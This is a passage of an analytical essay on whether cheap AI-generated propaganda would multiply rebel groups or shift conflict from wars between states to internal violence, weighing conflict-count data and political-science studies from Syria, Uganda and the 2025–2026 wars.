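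Ujjain's police are examining the phones of the people they arrested, mainly to learn whom those people contacted before and after the clash. The phones could also show whether their owners had seen the AI videos, who sent them, and when. If most of the stone-throwers first saw the videos after the clash, or never saw them, the police explanation would be wrong.

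## Whether cheaper messaging would multiply armed groups

The AI-made pictures and voices in Ujjain, Syria and Sudan reached crowds or served existing armies and militias. Nobody has traced the founding of an armed group to such material. According to the fragmentation claim, cheap messaging will change this by letting people who could not otherwise have built a movement recruit and pay their own fighters.

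A rebel group needs recruits, money, weapons, a base, and enough discipline to stop its men deserting or robbing the people who shelter them. Messages can bring in recruits and money from people who have never met the commander. They help with weapons only if they raise money and someone is willing to sell. Discipline depends mostly on pay, punishment and officers. A base depends on terrain, nearby borders and neighbours who won't inform on the group, and a commander without one is easy to arrest, however good his videos are. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, argue that even weak rebels can prolong a war if they operate in remote areas where the government can't finish them off.

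### Walter's argument about the internet

Political scientist Barbara Walter made the best-known case for the prediction before chatbots existed, writing about the internet in general. In *Why Civil Wars have Gotten Longer, Bloodier, and More Numerous*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, she points out that the founder of a rebel group once had to rely on local support to get started but can now look for recruits and donors all over the world. Groups with more sources of money survive longer and have less reason to cooperate, so she expects more of them to fight separately in the same war.

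Suppose a valley can feed 300 fighters and a band needs at least 100 to defend itself. The valley can support three bands, but if a bad harvest halves the food, two of them have to disband or merge with the third. If each commander can buy food with money from abroad, the harvest no longer forces anyone to merge.

Outside support may also lead rebels to treat civilians worse. Walter's *The New New Civil Wars* (Sustainable Security, 2017) cites studies in which rebels who depended on local people were less likely to abuse them, while those with substantial foreign support were more likely to use violence against civilians. Walter also expects fighters recruited abroad to go home and build new networks there.

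Her argument applies best to groups with rich sympathisers abroad. She explained in Good Authority that armed groups in Muslim countries had raised more money and recruits by appealing online to Sunnis worldwide and to the Gulf oil states. An ethnic minority with few relatives abroad has far fewer potential donors, even if AI can translate its appeals cheaply.

Walter did not measure how many groups the internet had added. In a workshop paper, Walter (2015) acknowledged that scholars had yet to explain why some civil wars produce more rebel groups than others. Fjelde and Nilsson (2018), in *The rise of rebel contenders*, offer an explanation that does not involve the internet. They studied civil conflicts worldwide from 1975 to 2013, looking for barriers to entry, meaning obstacles that new groups face and established ones do not. New groups were less likely to appear where the existing rebels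 had strong networks, built on ethnic ties or a left-wing ideology, and more likely to appear when the government negotiated or made democratic concessions.

These results suggest that established armed groups owe their lead to ties with families and villages. If so, AI would do much less to help new groups compete than it would if that lead came from media offices newcomers could not afford.

### Why crowded wars are worse

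Civil wars with more independent parties last longer. In *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* (2011), David Cunningham analysed more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War and counted the veto players in each, meaning the parties able to keep a war going until a settlement satisfies them. He found that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Wars with more veto players also killed more people, were more likely to involve genocide and were followed by shorter periods of peace.

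Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each party independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a draft agreement, two parties will both accept it 49 per cent of the time, and four will all accept it only 24 per cent of the time. Each party also has a reason to hold out for a better deal. But a long war gives factions more time to split, so some of the association may come from long wars producing more parties. Cunningham's earlier work recorded the parties month by month, which helps with this problem, but a war that is hard to settle for other reasons could both last longer and attract more groups.

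Most tiny groups are not veto players, meaning they cannot keep a war going on their own. If AI helped a hundred bands of thirty men set up professional-looking channels, but none could survive a determined attack, the war would not necessarily last longer.

Weak new groups can still make a conflict more violent. *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (Kathleen Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour, 2012) found that, in a sample of movements that sought self-rule between 1960 and 2008, those with more competing factions had more violence against the state, more fighting between factions and more attacks on civilians of their own ethnic group. When a new faction appeared, existing ones turned to violence to stay relevant. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (Kathleen Cunningham, 2013) found that divided movements were much more likely to end up in civil war. *Either with us or against us* (*Conflict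 Management and Peace Science*, 2026) presents evidence that former rebels also face targeted violence when rebel groups fragment.

*A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour, 2012) breaks fragmentation into the number of groups, how far shared institutions bind them together, and how evenly power is spread among them. Going from two groups to ten raises the number of pairs that could fight each other from one to 45. In Darfur, two main rebel groups launched a rebellion in 2003 and contained the clashes between them. Both later split, partly over a peace settlement, and fighting among the fragments spread across the region.

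A strong organisation can limit such infighting, sometimes brutally. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers killed the leaders of rival Tamil groups in the 1980s and then dominated the movement, after which there was less fighting between Tamils. Cheap messaging could easily increase the number of named groups in a movement, but it would have less influence on which group had the weapons to dominate the others.

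### Syria's thousands of groups

The war in Syria, which followed months of mostly peaceful protest in 2011, fits Walter's argument better than most. The Carter Center, a non-profit, recorded the formation of 5,004 armed groups there, according to a release reposted by TRANSCEND. Elizabeth Dickinson's *Playing with Fire* gives an estimate of 1,000 rebel brigades fighting the government after two and a half years. The two figures probably measure different things, since a band that forms, merges and later re-forms under a new name counts as two formations but is only one group at any given time.

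The Carter Center (2013) found the groups largely through their own announcements on YouTube, and it describes Facebook pages and Twitter accounts where they advertised their strength and accomplishments. It treated its figures for fighters as minimum estimates because they left out anyone who had not appeared online. But the same method makes Syria look unusual next to older wars, in which a band of twenty men might leave no record. Some of the 5,004 groups may have been counted because of YouTube but would have existed without it.

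The publicity did help raise money. Berman's *The Syria Twitter Financiers Post-Sanctions* describes Gulf fundraisers who advertised their work on social media, some of whom documented their trips to meet rebel leaders in Syria. Wealthy patrons hundreds of kilometres away helped decide which of hundreds of groups could pay salaries, according to The Japan Times' *Private money pours into Syrian conflict as donors pick sides* (2013). Dickinson, in Lawfare, linked this financing to a more fragmented opposition. If donors choose among commanders, a lieutenant who quarrels with his commander can look for a donor of his own.

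Nobody knows how much of the money collected by Gulf networks reached fighters. A senior American official put the total at hundreds of millions of dollars, but The Japan Times' *Syria Islamists rake in funds* (2013) notes that this included donations to real charities, and that organisers hid the share that went to radical groups.

The fundraisers also had advantages that a text generator can't supply. Several were already famous as television preachers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). Wealth and the law also mattered. When Saudi Arabia banned private fundraising for the rebels in May 2012, donations moved to Qatar and Kuwait, where the authorities were more permissive. Governments could therefore redirect the money without silencing the messages, since an appeal on Twitter could reach a Saudi donor as easily as a Kuwaiti one.

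Foreign governments also divided the rebels. The Carter Center's *Syria Countrywide Conflict Report # 4* (2014) concluded that foreign support had "largely contributed" to their lack of unity. The Center's *Syria Countrywide Conflict Report No. 5* (2015) describes friendly states running competing initiatives, and borders so open that each faction could keep in touch with its own backers. Foreign intelligence and military advisers working from Turkey trained and armed a limited number of groups, and in early 2015 they gave advanced anti-tank missiles to only four groups in the north. In earlier research on many wars, Fjelde and Nilsson found that groups with support from a foreign state were more likely to fight other rebels.

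The number of groups eventually fell. A later survey by the Counter Extremism Project profiled 12 main factions in Greater Idlib, in the north-west, four of them allied with the dominant group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. The survey left out minor groups and most of the country, so its count isn't comparable with the figure of 5,004. Rebels could use social media both when their movement was splintering and when one organisation was taking control, so online publicity alone can't explain both changes.

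### The Islamic State's recruits

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014, is the best-known example of online recruitment. Joana Cook and Gina Vale of King's College London counted 41,490 foreign citizens from 80 countries who became affiliated with it there. About a quarter of them were women and children, so the number of foreign fighters was smaller.

Propaganda was rarely the only influence on recruits. In 2016, Germany's federal criminal police examined 784 people who had left for Syria or Iraq. Where the police knew how radicalisation had begun, friends had played a part in just over half of cases and the internet in a little under half. Many people appear in both groups, so these figures don't show how much propaganda mattered relative to personal contacts. In *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, Sean Reynolds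 and Mohammed Hafez found stronger support for recruitment through personal ties than through social media.

A recruit also had to cross a border and convince a suspicious organisation that he was not a spy. The Islamic State's entry forms, leaked in 2016, had a field for who had recommended each new arrival. AI could take over recruiters' early conversations and hold them with thousands of people at once. But the organisation would have little reason to trust a chatbot's recommendation, and police could use chatbots to pose as recruits.

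Foreigners were not the main source of the organisation's strength either. According to the Carter Center's 2014 report, it grew as angry young Sunnis joined, mostly from Iraq. It captured American equipment from Iraqi soldiers who had deserted, and fought for oil and gas in eastern Syria worth an estimated 50 million dollars a month. Two years of production at that rate would be worth 1.2 billion dollars, probably more than all the private donations from the Gulf. Its recruitment rose again after an American-led coalition began bombing it, which suggests that some of the recruitment people credit to its videos was a response to events.

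The Islamic State, which was famous for its messaging, had a mixed effect on the number of armed groups. It added one to the war in Syria in 2013, when it broke with al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, Jabhat al-Nusra, in a dispute over who should lead. But it left fewer groups wherever it ruled, because it made the others pledge loyalty, retreat or die. When the al-Shaetat tribe revolted in 2014, the Islamic State killed about 800 of the tribe's men.

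### Why most new groups fail

Syria's groups could advertise openly because the state had already lost control of much of the country. Elsewhere, a new group usually has to hide. In *How Insurgency Begins*, Janet Lewis reconstructed the history of all 16 rebel groups that formed in Uganda from 1986 onward. Only four became a serious threat to the government. The other 12 could not hold a base in the country for more than a month or two.

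Lewis argues that new rebels need villagers' silence more than food or recruits, because a few informers can lead the army to them. Villagers decide whether to inform partly based on rumours about how strong and just the rebels are. Messages therefore matter from the start, but the rumours that influence villagers come from relatives. Rebel groups that formed in areas with a single ethnic group were more likely to survive, because family networks there spread favourable rumours more effectively.

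Publicity can destroy an armed group while it is still forming. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of the rebel groups formed in Africa between 1997 and 2015 started in rural areas, and that only about 11 per cent formed within a year of a protest nearby. Many groups begin with small, anonymous attacks that bring in weapons and show how the state responds. Officials often mistake these groups for bandits and do little. In northern Mozambique, Islamist insurgents carried out attacks for months without claiming them, and the government dismissed the violence as crime. A founder who advertises for recruits online can no longer pass for a bandit.

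Cheap messaging may therefore add groups to existing wars more often than it starts new wars. Suppose it doubled the number of attempted rebellions in a country like Uganda from 16 to 32. If a quarter of the extra groups survived, as before, the government would face eight serious threats instead of four. But founders who started only because publicity had become cheap would probably have weaker ties to nearby villages. If only one in 16 of the extra groups survived, the government would face five serious threats.

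### Larger organisations and governments

Established organisations can use AI too. *A Call to Arms* (2025) notes that rebels can widen their pool of recruits by appealing to more sections of society. With AI, a large group could write separate appeals to farmers, students and several ethnic minorities, and attract people who might otherwise have founded their own groups. It can also use messages against competitors. The Syrian Revolutionaries' Front had earned a reputation for criminality, which its rival Jabhat al-Nusra promoted online. By the end of 2014, Jabhat al-Nusra had driven the group out of Idlib by force.

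Governments have still more to gain, because organisers who recruit online leave records that AI can search. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. This is good evidence that AI can deter people from gathering in a strong state with many cameras and police, but weaker evidence about armed bands in remote places. Lewis's work suggests that rebels are deterred when the state has better information, since few people try to start a group where they expect the state to find them. But in her account that information comes from villagers, and facial-recognition cameras in the capital can't replace them.

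Surveillance can also backfire if a government uses it to punish whole communities. *One for All*, a study of armed groups that fought governments between 1946 and 2008, found that massive state violence against the civilians whom rebels claimed to represent raised the risk that the rebels would split. Governments may even want rebels to split. Bakke and colleagues note that persuading factions to change sides has become central to fighting insurgents, and AI would make it cheaper to send each commander a separate offer, or forged evidence that his allies were cheating him. If governments did this, they would create some of the extra groups themselves.

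### Signs that AI had added groups

A rise in the number of recorded armed groups would not be enough to show that cheaper messaging had multiplied them. Lewis identified 83 armed groups that formed in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and only 32 per cent of them appear in the standard Uppsala conflict data, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Online publicity could bring more of the missing groups to researchers' notice, as phone coverage does with attacks, and so raise the recorded number even if no additional groups formed.

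People could also use AI to invent armed groups, which would inflate the count. One man with a video generator could announce ten brigades, each with its own flag and commander, to impress donors or frighten a government. Researchers who relied on online announcements, as the Carter Center did in Syria, would need evidence of attacks, prisoners or captured weapons before counting a group.

More convincing evidence would come from the groups' own records. Seized phones and bank transfers could show whether a founder attracted his first donors and fighters with AI-written appeals, and interviews with former members could show whether he had tried and failed to attract them without such appeals. The new groups would also have to survive beyond the first few months, when most new groups in Uganda failed, and command their own fighters instead of taking orders from a larger organisation.

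Models learn to write well in some languages years before others, which may offer a natural experiment. Researchers could compare how many armed groups form in neighbouring conflict areas before and after a model becomes fluent in the language of one of them. If more groups formed there, but not next door, AI would be a plausible cause. The comparison would mislead if that area were also richer and had better phone coverage, since money and phones could explain the extra groups.

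## Whether internal violence would replace wars between states

Even if AI led to more riots, rebel groups and civil wars, these would replace wars between states only if governments fought one another less often as a result. Yearly conflict counts and the long record of governments backing their rivals' rebels can help test this claim.

### Conflict counts from 2023 to 2026

Interstate conflicts have become more common since chatbots arrived. Uppsala University's *UCDP* recorded two in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most in its data, which begin in 1946.

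| Year | Interstate conflicts | Civil conflicts | All conflicts involving a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 57 | 59 |
| 2024 | 4 | 57 | 61 |
| 2025 | 8 | 57 | 65 |

*Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) reports 59 conflicts in 2023 and 65 in 2024. On these figures, conflicts between states account for the whole increase, and the internal share, calculated by subtracting interstate conflicts from the totals, fell from 97 to 88 per cent.

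Uppsala may since have revised the total for 2024. Rustad (2026) writes in *Conflict Trends* that 65 is six more than in any earlier year, so no earlier year had more than 59. If so, there were at most 55 civil conflicts in 2024, and the number rose slightly in 2025. Either way, internal conflict did not replace conflict between states.

Bartlett (2026) reports in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* that Uppsala counted about 244,600 deaths in 2025, up from 187,000. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 39 per cent of the 2025 deaths. Deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 to about 76,500, mostly because of the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, so a single massacre can make one year look like a turn toward internal violence. All other deaths, taken together, fell slightly, because the rise of 62,300 in deaths from one-sided violence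 was larger than the rise in total deaths.

The 75 non-state conflicts of 2025 killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013. The fall is weak evidence about communal violence, since DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) reports a notable drop in killings between Mexican drug cartels. ACLED, whose data include the lynch mobs that Uppsala leaves out, logged 18,378 riots in the year to mid-November 2025 and classed 12,305 of them as mob violence. That is close to the average of about 18,000 riots a year in ACLED's six-year total of more than 110,000. ACLED also recorded more armed groups ceasing activity (1,674) than starting it (906).

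The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts fewer interstate conflicts than Uppsala. Its *Global trends in armed conflict* lists six in 2025, up from three in 2024, and describes most fighting as internal. Both lists include Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel, India–Pakistan, Afghanistan–Pakistan and Cambodia–Thailand. Uppsala adds Israel's conflict with Syria and two conflicts with Yemen, one in which Israel fought the Houthis and one in which the United States and Britain did. The two Yemen conflicts are interstate only if the Houthis, a movement that controls Yemen's capital, count as its government.

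SIPRI adds the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the Rwandan government has backed a rebel group called M23. Such a war can be classified as civil or interstate, because a government that arms rebels and also sends its own soldiers is both sponsoring a rebellion and fighting a rival. Mixing sources would therefore be a serious error. If SIPRI still counts six interstate conflicts in 2026, comparing that with Uppsala's eight for 2025 would suggest a fall that never happened.

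The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research (HIIK) also counts disputes without any violence. HIIK (2026) lists 241 conflicts inside states and 60 between states in 2025, both unchanged from 2024, even though the Cambodia–Thailand and Iran–Israel disputes escalated to full wars. Together with the doubling in Uppsala's count, this suggests that governments mostly began fighting over disputes they already had. Rustad makes the same point about several border disputes. The substitution claim is about how governments pursue such disputes, and in 2025 more governments used open force.

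The datasets disagree even on whether total deaths rose or fell in 2025. SIPRI (2026), using ACLED's data, estimates a fall from 249,000 in 2024 to 238,000 in 2025, while Uppsala's data show a steep rise. The two totals for 2025 nearly match, partly by coincidence. ACLED's data include far fewer deaths in Sudan (18,447) than Uppsala's, and 78,350 in Ukraine against Uppsala's 94,700 for the whole war, so they must include many more deaths elsewhere.

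Nobody has full counts for 2026 yet, but the year has brought two large wars between states. Pakistan and Afghanistan have been at war since 21 February. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on several Gulf states, which struck back. Both wars were still going on in early December, and the war with Iran had killed at least 9,000 people. Internal wars also worsened in September, when Ethiopia's civil war resumed and the Houthis, who are allied with Iran, launched an offensive that escalated Yemen's civil war.

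### Why the counts cannot show an effect of AI

The rise in interstate conflict doesn't show that AI causes wars between states, either. Therése Pettersson, who manages the Uppsala data, told Bartlett that her team cannot establish a direct causal link even between particular American policies and the conflicts of 2025. The effect of AI is even harder to isolate, because its use has grown in both peaceful and warring countries.

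The numbers are also too small to reveal a modest effect. If AI messaging had raised the number of civil conflicts by 5 per cent, it would have added about three to the 57, and revisions to the data can change the count by nearly as many. Two of the eight interstate conflicts count as interstate only because the Houthis are classified as a government.

Most of the changes have other possible explanations. PRIO attributes the return of interstate conflict to geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and escalation in the Middle East. Clionadh Raleigh, the head of ACLED, thinks record violence by states comes mainly from regimes trying to secure their authority while power shifts between countries. Higher defence spending and weaker international oversight make it easier for these regimes to use force. Raleigh also expects AI warfare to leave the rates and forms of conflict unchanged, but she was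 writing about weapons, so her view is not evidence about propaganda.

The counts neither support substitution nor rule it out, because they don't show how many interstate conflicts there would have been without AI. The eight in 2025 could be a reduction from eleven, but a count of twenty could also have been a reduction from some higher number. The case for substitution has to rest on evidence about how governments choose between fighting a rival and undermining it.

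### Why a government might prefer subversion

Nuclear weapons give some governments a strong reason to avoid open war. In the 1960s, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that two nuclear powers may feel freer to fight at lower levels if each is confident that the other won't risk all-out war. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, and the Cold War fits it well. In Angola, the United States and South Africa backed the UNITA rebels while the Soviet Union and Cuba backed the government, but the two superpowers never fought each other there.

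The argument from nuclear deterrence applies to few of today's wars. Of the eight interstate conflicts in 2025, only the one between India and Pakistan was between two nuclear powers. The fighting stopped after four days, perhaps because both sides feared escalation, but their nuclear weapons had not prevented it from starting.

A more general reason for governments to support foreign rebels is cost. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010), by the political scientist Idean Salehyan, describes this support as a way to delegate war. The sponsor avoids much of the cost of fighting but gives up some control over what the rebels do. *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone, 2024) adds that governments are more likely to switch to sponsorship as its costs fall relative to the alternatives. Iran, for example, supports militant groups to counter Saudi influence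 and keep leverage over Israel.

Suppose a government values a piece of disputed territory at 100 units. An invasion would cost 60 and have a 70 per cent chance of winning it, for an expected gain of 10. Backing rebels would cost 20 and have a 20 per cent chance, for an expected gain of zero, so the government invades. If AI cut the cost of backing rebels from 20 to 5, the expected gain would be 15, and the government would back the rebels instead, substituting internal violence for a war between states.

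But sponsors mostly supply things that AI messaging can't replace, such as weapons, money, training and shelter. If propaganda made up only a tenth of the cost and AI made it free, backing rebels would cost 18 and bring an expected gain of 2, so the government would still invade.

Now suppose a government is too weak to invade anyone. If backing rebels would cost it 21 units for an expected benefit of 20, it does nothing. If AI cut that cost by 2 units, the government would expect to gain 1 and would back the rebels. This would add to internal violence without replacing a war, because the government would not have started one anyway.

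Governments can also undermine a rival without organising a full rebellion. Melissa Lee argues in *Crippling Leviathan* (2020) that foreign subversion helps explain why some governments cannot control their own territory. A hostile neighbour supports local groups that resist the government's authority, which weakens the government without any conquest. AI could help the neighbour write to discontented people across the border in their own language. The neighbour would still need local groups willing to act for it, and those groups may need more than messages. Russia gave the separatists in eastern Ukraine weapons and fighters as well as propaganda.

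Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI works best with good data and clear judgements about what to aim for, and that war tends to destroy both. AI should therefore be more useful in long, ambiguous contests short of war than on the battlefield. If so, it would help subversion more than fighting.

That is less certain now that, according to SIPRI, armed forces routinely use AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and swarms of drones. If AI makes both invasion and subversion easier, governments might do more of both. Lindsay could still be right that AI helps subversion more, but the difference would have to be large before a government with a strong army stopped using that army.

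### Foreign sponsors and civil war since 1970

Sponsorship shifts conflict into a rival's territory only if it starts wars that would not otherwise have happened or enlarges existing ones. Rubin and Malone tested this on 1,274 conflicts between an armed group and a government from 1970 to 2012, including conflicts with groups too small to appear in Uppsala's data. Foreign governments had sponsored 328 of the groups, and 52 per cent of these fought a civil war, compared with 10 per cent of the groups without a sponsor. The study defined a civil war using Uppsala's threshold of 25 deaths in a year.

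Sponsors may pick groups that are likely to fight anyway. Groups with a political wing, or with members who had combat experience, were more likely to receive support. Rubin and Malone therefore built a model that predicted civil war from the characteristics that attract sponsors, and checked whether adding sponsorship improved it. Given one group that fought a civil war and one that did not, the model rated the first as more likely to have fought 89.7 per cent of the time without sponsorship and 92.1 per cent with it. They concluded that sponsorship has little explanatory value of its own.

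This evidence is weaker than it seems, for the same reason as Danning's prediction test of hate radio. Sponsorship could cause many wars while rarely changing which of two groups is more likely to fight. Adding sponsorship also improved the model's overall fit by far more than chance would explain, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion.

The dataset records whether a group ever had a sponsor but not when, so some support may have come after the war began. A separate dataset that Rubin and Malone cite suggests support often came earlier. Of 126 foreign-backed groups that fought civil wars between 1970 and 2010, 81 received their first support before reaching 25 deaths.

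The study's findings on which rebels get a sponsor are more useful for judging substitution. One of the best predictors was whether the target government already had a militarised dispute with a neighbour. Support for rebels and open confrontation therefore tend to occur together, whereas support should be less common where there is open confrontation if governments usually backed rebels instead of confronting a rival. But a militarised dispute may be only a threat or a show of force, and the same hostility may explain both, so this does not show that either causes the other.

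Rubin and Malone also caution that sponsorship may hasten civil wars and make them longer and bloodier, even if it doesn't decide whether they happen. AI propaganda from abroad could have a similar effect. It would then add deaths to existing wars without changing Uppsala's count of conflicts.

### How internal wars draw in other governments

Internal violence can lead to war between states. In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (2008), Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz found that states with civil wars were substantially more likely to enter militarised disputes with other states. From accounts of what each dispute was about, they found that most of the added risk came from disputes over the civil war itself, such as when a foreign government intervened or the government at war attacked a neighbour that was helping its rebels. Unrelated disputes explained little of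 the increase, which counts against the idea that leaders start wars abroad to distract people from trouble at home.

The interstate conflicts on Uppsala's list for 2025 fit this pattern.

| Interstate conflict | Link to an armed group or an internal war |
|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia backed separatists in eastern Ukraine for eight years before it invaded in 2022 |
| Iran–Israel | Iran backs Hamas and Hezbollah, which have both fought Israel |
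| India–Pakistan | India blamed Pakistan for a deadly attack by gunmen in Kashmir, and Pakistan denied involvement |
| Afghanistan–Pakistan | Pakistan accuses Afghanistan's Taliban government of harbouring Pakistani militants, which it denies |
| Israel–Syria | Israel bombed Damascus during the fighting around Suwayda and said it was protecting the Druze |
| Israel–Yemen | The Houthis, one side in Yemen's civil war, attacked Israel over the war in Gaza |
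| United States and Britain–Yemen | The Houthis attacked ships over the war in Gaza |
| Cambodia–Thailand | None, since the dispute is about the border |

Seven of the eight have such a link. This does not show how often support for rebels leads to war, because the table includes only governments that fought. A fair estimate would also have to include the many governments that accuse a neighbour of sheltering militants but never attack it.

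The conflict between Israel and Syria is the most direct example of how communal violence can spread. HIIK rated the July 2025 fighting around Suwayda as a war, and Israeli aircraft were bombing Damascus within days of its start. If AI messaging ever caused a massacre, a neighbouring state with ties to the victims could intervene in the same way.

Rubin and Malone describe escalation to direct confrontation as sponsors' chief worry, and note that Israel has often used force against neighbours that support its enemies. Sponsors can also lose control of the groups they back. After violence surged in December 2001, Pakistan's government tried to calm relations with India, but the militants it had supported in Kashmir kept fighting.

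The proxy wars of the Cold War are the best evidence that internal violence can replace wars between states, but the United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. Most rivals today are neighbours, so militants can cross the border and armies can follow them back. Kashmir is therefore a better guide than Angola to what would happen if more governments took up subversion.

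### The limits of subversion

Subversion would replace war only if it gave governments enough of what they want. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, doubts that it does. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that an operation can gain speed, intensity or control only by losing some of the others. Fast operations that do serious damage are likely to escape control, and keeping an operation under control tends to make it slow or weak. His evidence comes from Russian hacking in Ukraine. In 2017, for example, Russian malware aimed at Ukrainian companies spread around the world and did billions of dollars of damage, some of it to businesses in Russia.

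Inciting people across a border creates a similar problem of control. A government that spreads a rumour to set two communities against each other can't choose where riots break out or stop the rumour when it wants to negotiate. In India, people were still sharing the Karachi kidnapping video a year after a fact-checker debunked it.

Secrecy also makes it harder to win concessions. A rival that does not know which government is behind the unrest has no reason to offer that government anything, and a rival that does know can retaliate. A government with an army on the border can promise to withdraw it in return for a concession, but a sponsor that denies any involvement cannot offer to end the unrest.

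AI would probably make subversion faster but not much easier to control. The gain in speed would be limited, because finding local allies and gaining their trust takes most of the time. The foreign campaigns that AI companies have exposed so far drew little engagement, so AI has not yet made subversion an obvious replacement for an army.

From 2014, the Russian government backed separatists in Ukraine, hacked power companies and spread propaganda. When this failed to bring Ukraine back under its influence, Russia launched a full invasion in February 2022. Subversion may have delayed the invasion for eight years. In 2021, Ukraine would have looked like a good example of subversion replacing war, but a year later it would have looked like the opposite. Any claim that a government has replaced war with subversion is therefore provisional until the dispute ends.

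Governments can also use messaging and military force together. An Israeli-backed campaign used AI videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government, and Israel also bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. In this case, messaging accompanied war between states rather than replacing it.

### AI fakes in wars between states

AI messaging could also make wars between states more likely by angering the public on both sides, which is the opposite of what the substitution claim predicts. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is an obvious place to look for this effect. In the best-known fake, altered footage of an earlier press conference made a Pakistani army spokesman appear to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people saw the clip, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine.

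The clip appeared after India's first strikes on 7 May, so it can't have caused them. India said it was responding to the killing of 26 people in Kashmir on 22 April. The two governments agreed to stop fighting on 10 May, although false reports were still circulating widely. If fakes had driven the decisions, a quick ceasefire would have been less likely. But this is only one case, and foreign governments were pressing both sides to stop.

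The order of events was similar when Israel and Iran fought in June 2025. The technology news site 404 Media reported that fake videos and images of destruction flooded social media, but the two countries were already bombing each other. Some of the material was of unknown origin and filled gaps left by official news blackouts, which make fakes more convincing because people have less real footage to compare them with. National leaders shared other AI-made content as propaganda.

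During the 2026 war, propagandists have also used AI to try to reach the enemy's public. The Iranian company Explosive Media made AI videos in the style of Lego films for the Iranian government, mocking Donald Trump and the American war effort. They drew millions of views within a month, and many of the accounts that shared them were American. Videos like these could make a war less popular in the country that started it. Nobody has measured whether they did, and Americans had other reasons to oppose the war, including the price of fuel.

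Public anger matters less at the start of a war between states because a few leaders make the decision. American public opinion is against the war with Iran. Trump ordered the attack after meetings with Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who had lobbied for it. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, more than eight months after the fighting began, and many observers partly blamed the war.

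Messages to the public should therefore affect communal violence more directly than interstate war. A message that persuades 50 people in a town to attack their neighbours may lead to deaths that night, but even if a message persuades 50,000 people that their country should invade another, an invasion still requires a government order. This is a reason to expect AI messaging to change internal violence more than interstate war, but not to expect fewer interstate wars.

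An angry public can still make it harder for leaders to back down. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that leaders who threaten a rival publicly suffer politically at home if they then retreat. Fakes that inflame people during a crisis could increase that damage. But fake footage of enemy losses could also help convince each public that its own side won, which would let both governments stop without looking weak. After the fighting in May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani governments both claimed victory.

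The strongest evidence that an AI fake helped cause an interstate war would be proof that it circulated before the decision to attack, together with records showing that it deceived officials or that leaders felt the public anger it caused. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades. Fakes that appear after the first strike are much easier to find, so collections of wartime fakes will make AI's role in starting wars look larger than it was.

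### Replacing wars or adding to them

A rise in both internal violence and wars between states is a better forecast than a shift from one to the other, although none of the evidence isolates the effect of AI. Since 2023, interstate conflicts have multiplied while civil conflicts have held steady or grown. Civil wars raise the risk of disputes between states, and governments more often support rebels when they are already in such disputes. The evidence for substitution is older and narrower, and mostly concerns motives. Governments do weigh the burdens of war against those of backing rebels, and nuclear rivals in the Cold War did fight through other people's wars.

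Cheaper subversion could still prevent some wars. Whether it prevented more than it caused would depend on how many governments took it up and how often it escalated. Suppose that 5 of 100 pairs of rival governments would otherwise go to war over the next ten years. If cheaper subversion led a government in one of those 5 pairs to undermine its rival instead of invading, and governments in 10 of the other 95 pairs to do so instead of doing nothing, it would prevent one war and produce 11 campaigns of subversion.

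If one in five of those campaigns provoked a war between the two governments, there would be about two new wars for each one prevented. If only one in 20 did, there would be fewer wars between states but more internal violence. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why subversion is likely to add more conflict than it replaces. Most rivals are at peace at any given time, so far more governments could take up subversion for the first time than could give up a war for it.

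The internal share of conflicts can also grow without internal violence replacing wars between states. If civil conflicts rose from 57 to 90 and interstate conflicts stayed at 8, the internal share would rise from 88 to 92 per cent. For one to replace the other, the number of interstate conflicts would have to fall, and fall most among governments that had taken up subversion.

Researchers could look for substitution by following pairs of rival governments over time. If it were happening, armed clashes between them would become rarer after one stepped up covert messaging to the other's population. But governments also step up propaganda when they are preparing for war, which would make messaging look like a cause of war even if it had no effect. As with the number of armed groups, the release of the first AI model fluent in the rival's language would offer a better test, because it has nothing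 to do with the rivalry between the two governments.

Even that study would need many years of data, because the number of interstate conflicts is small. If AI messaging halved the 2025 number, it would fall to four, the same as in 2024, and a few ceasefires could cause the same drop.
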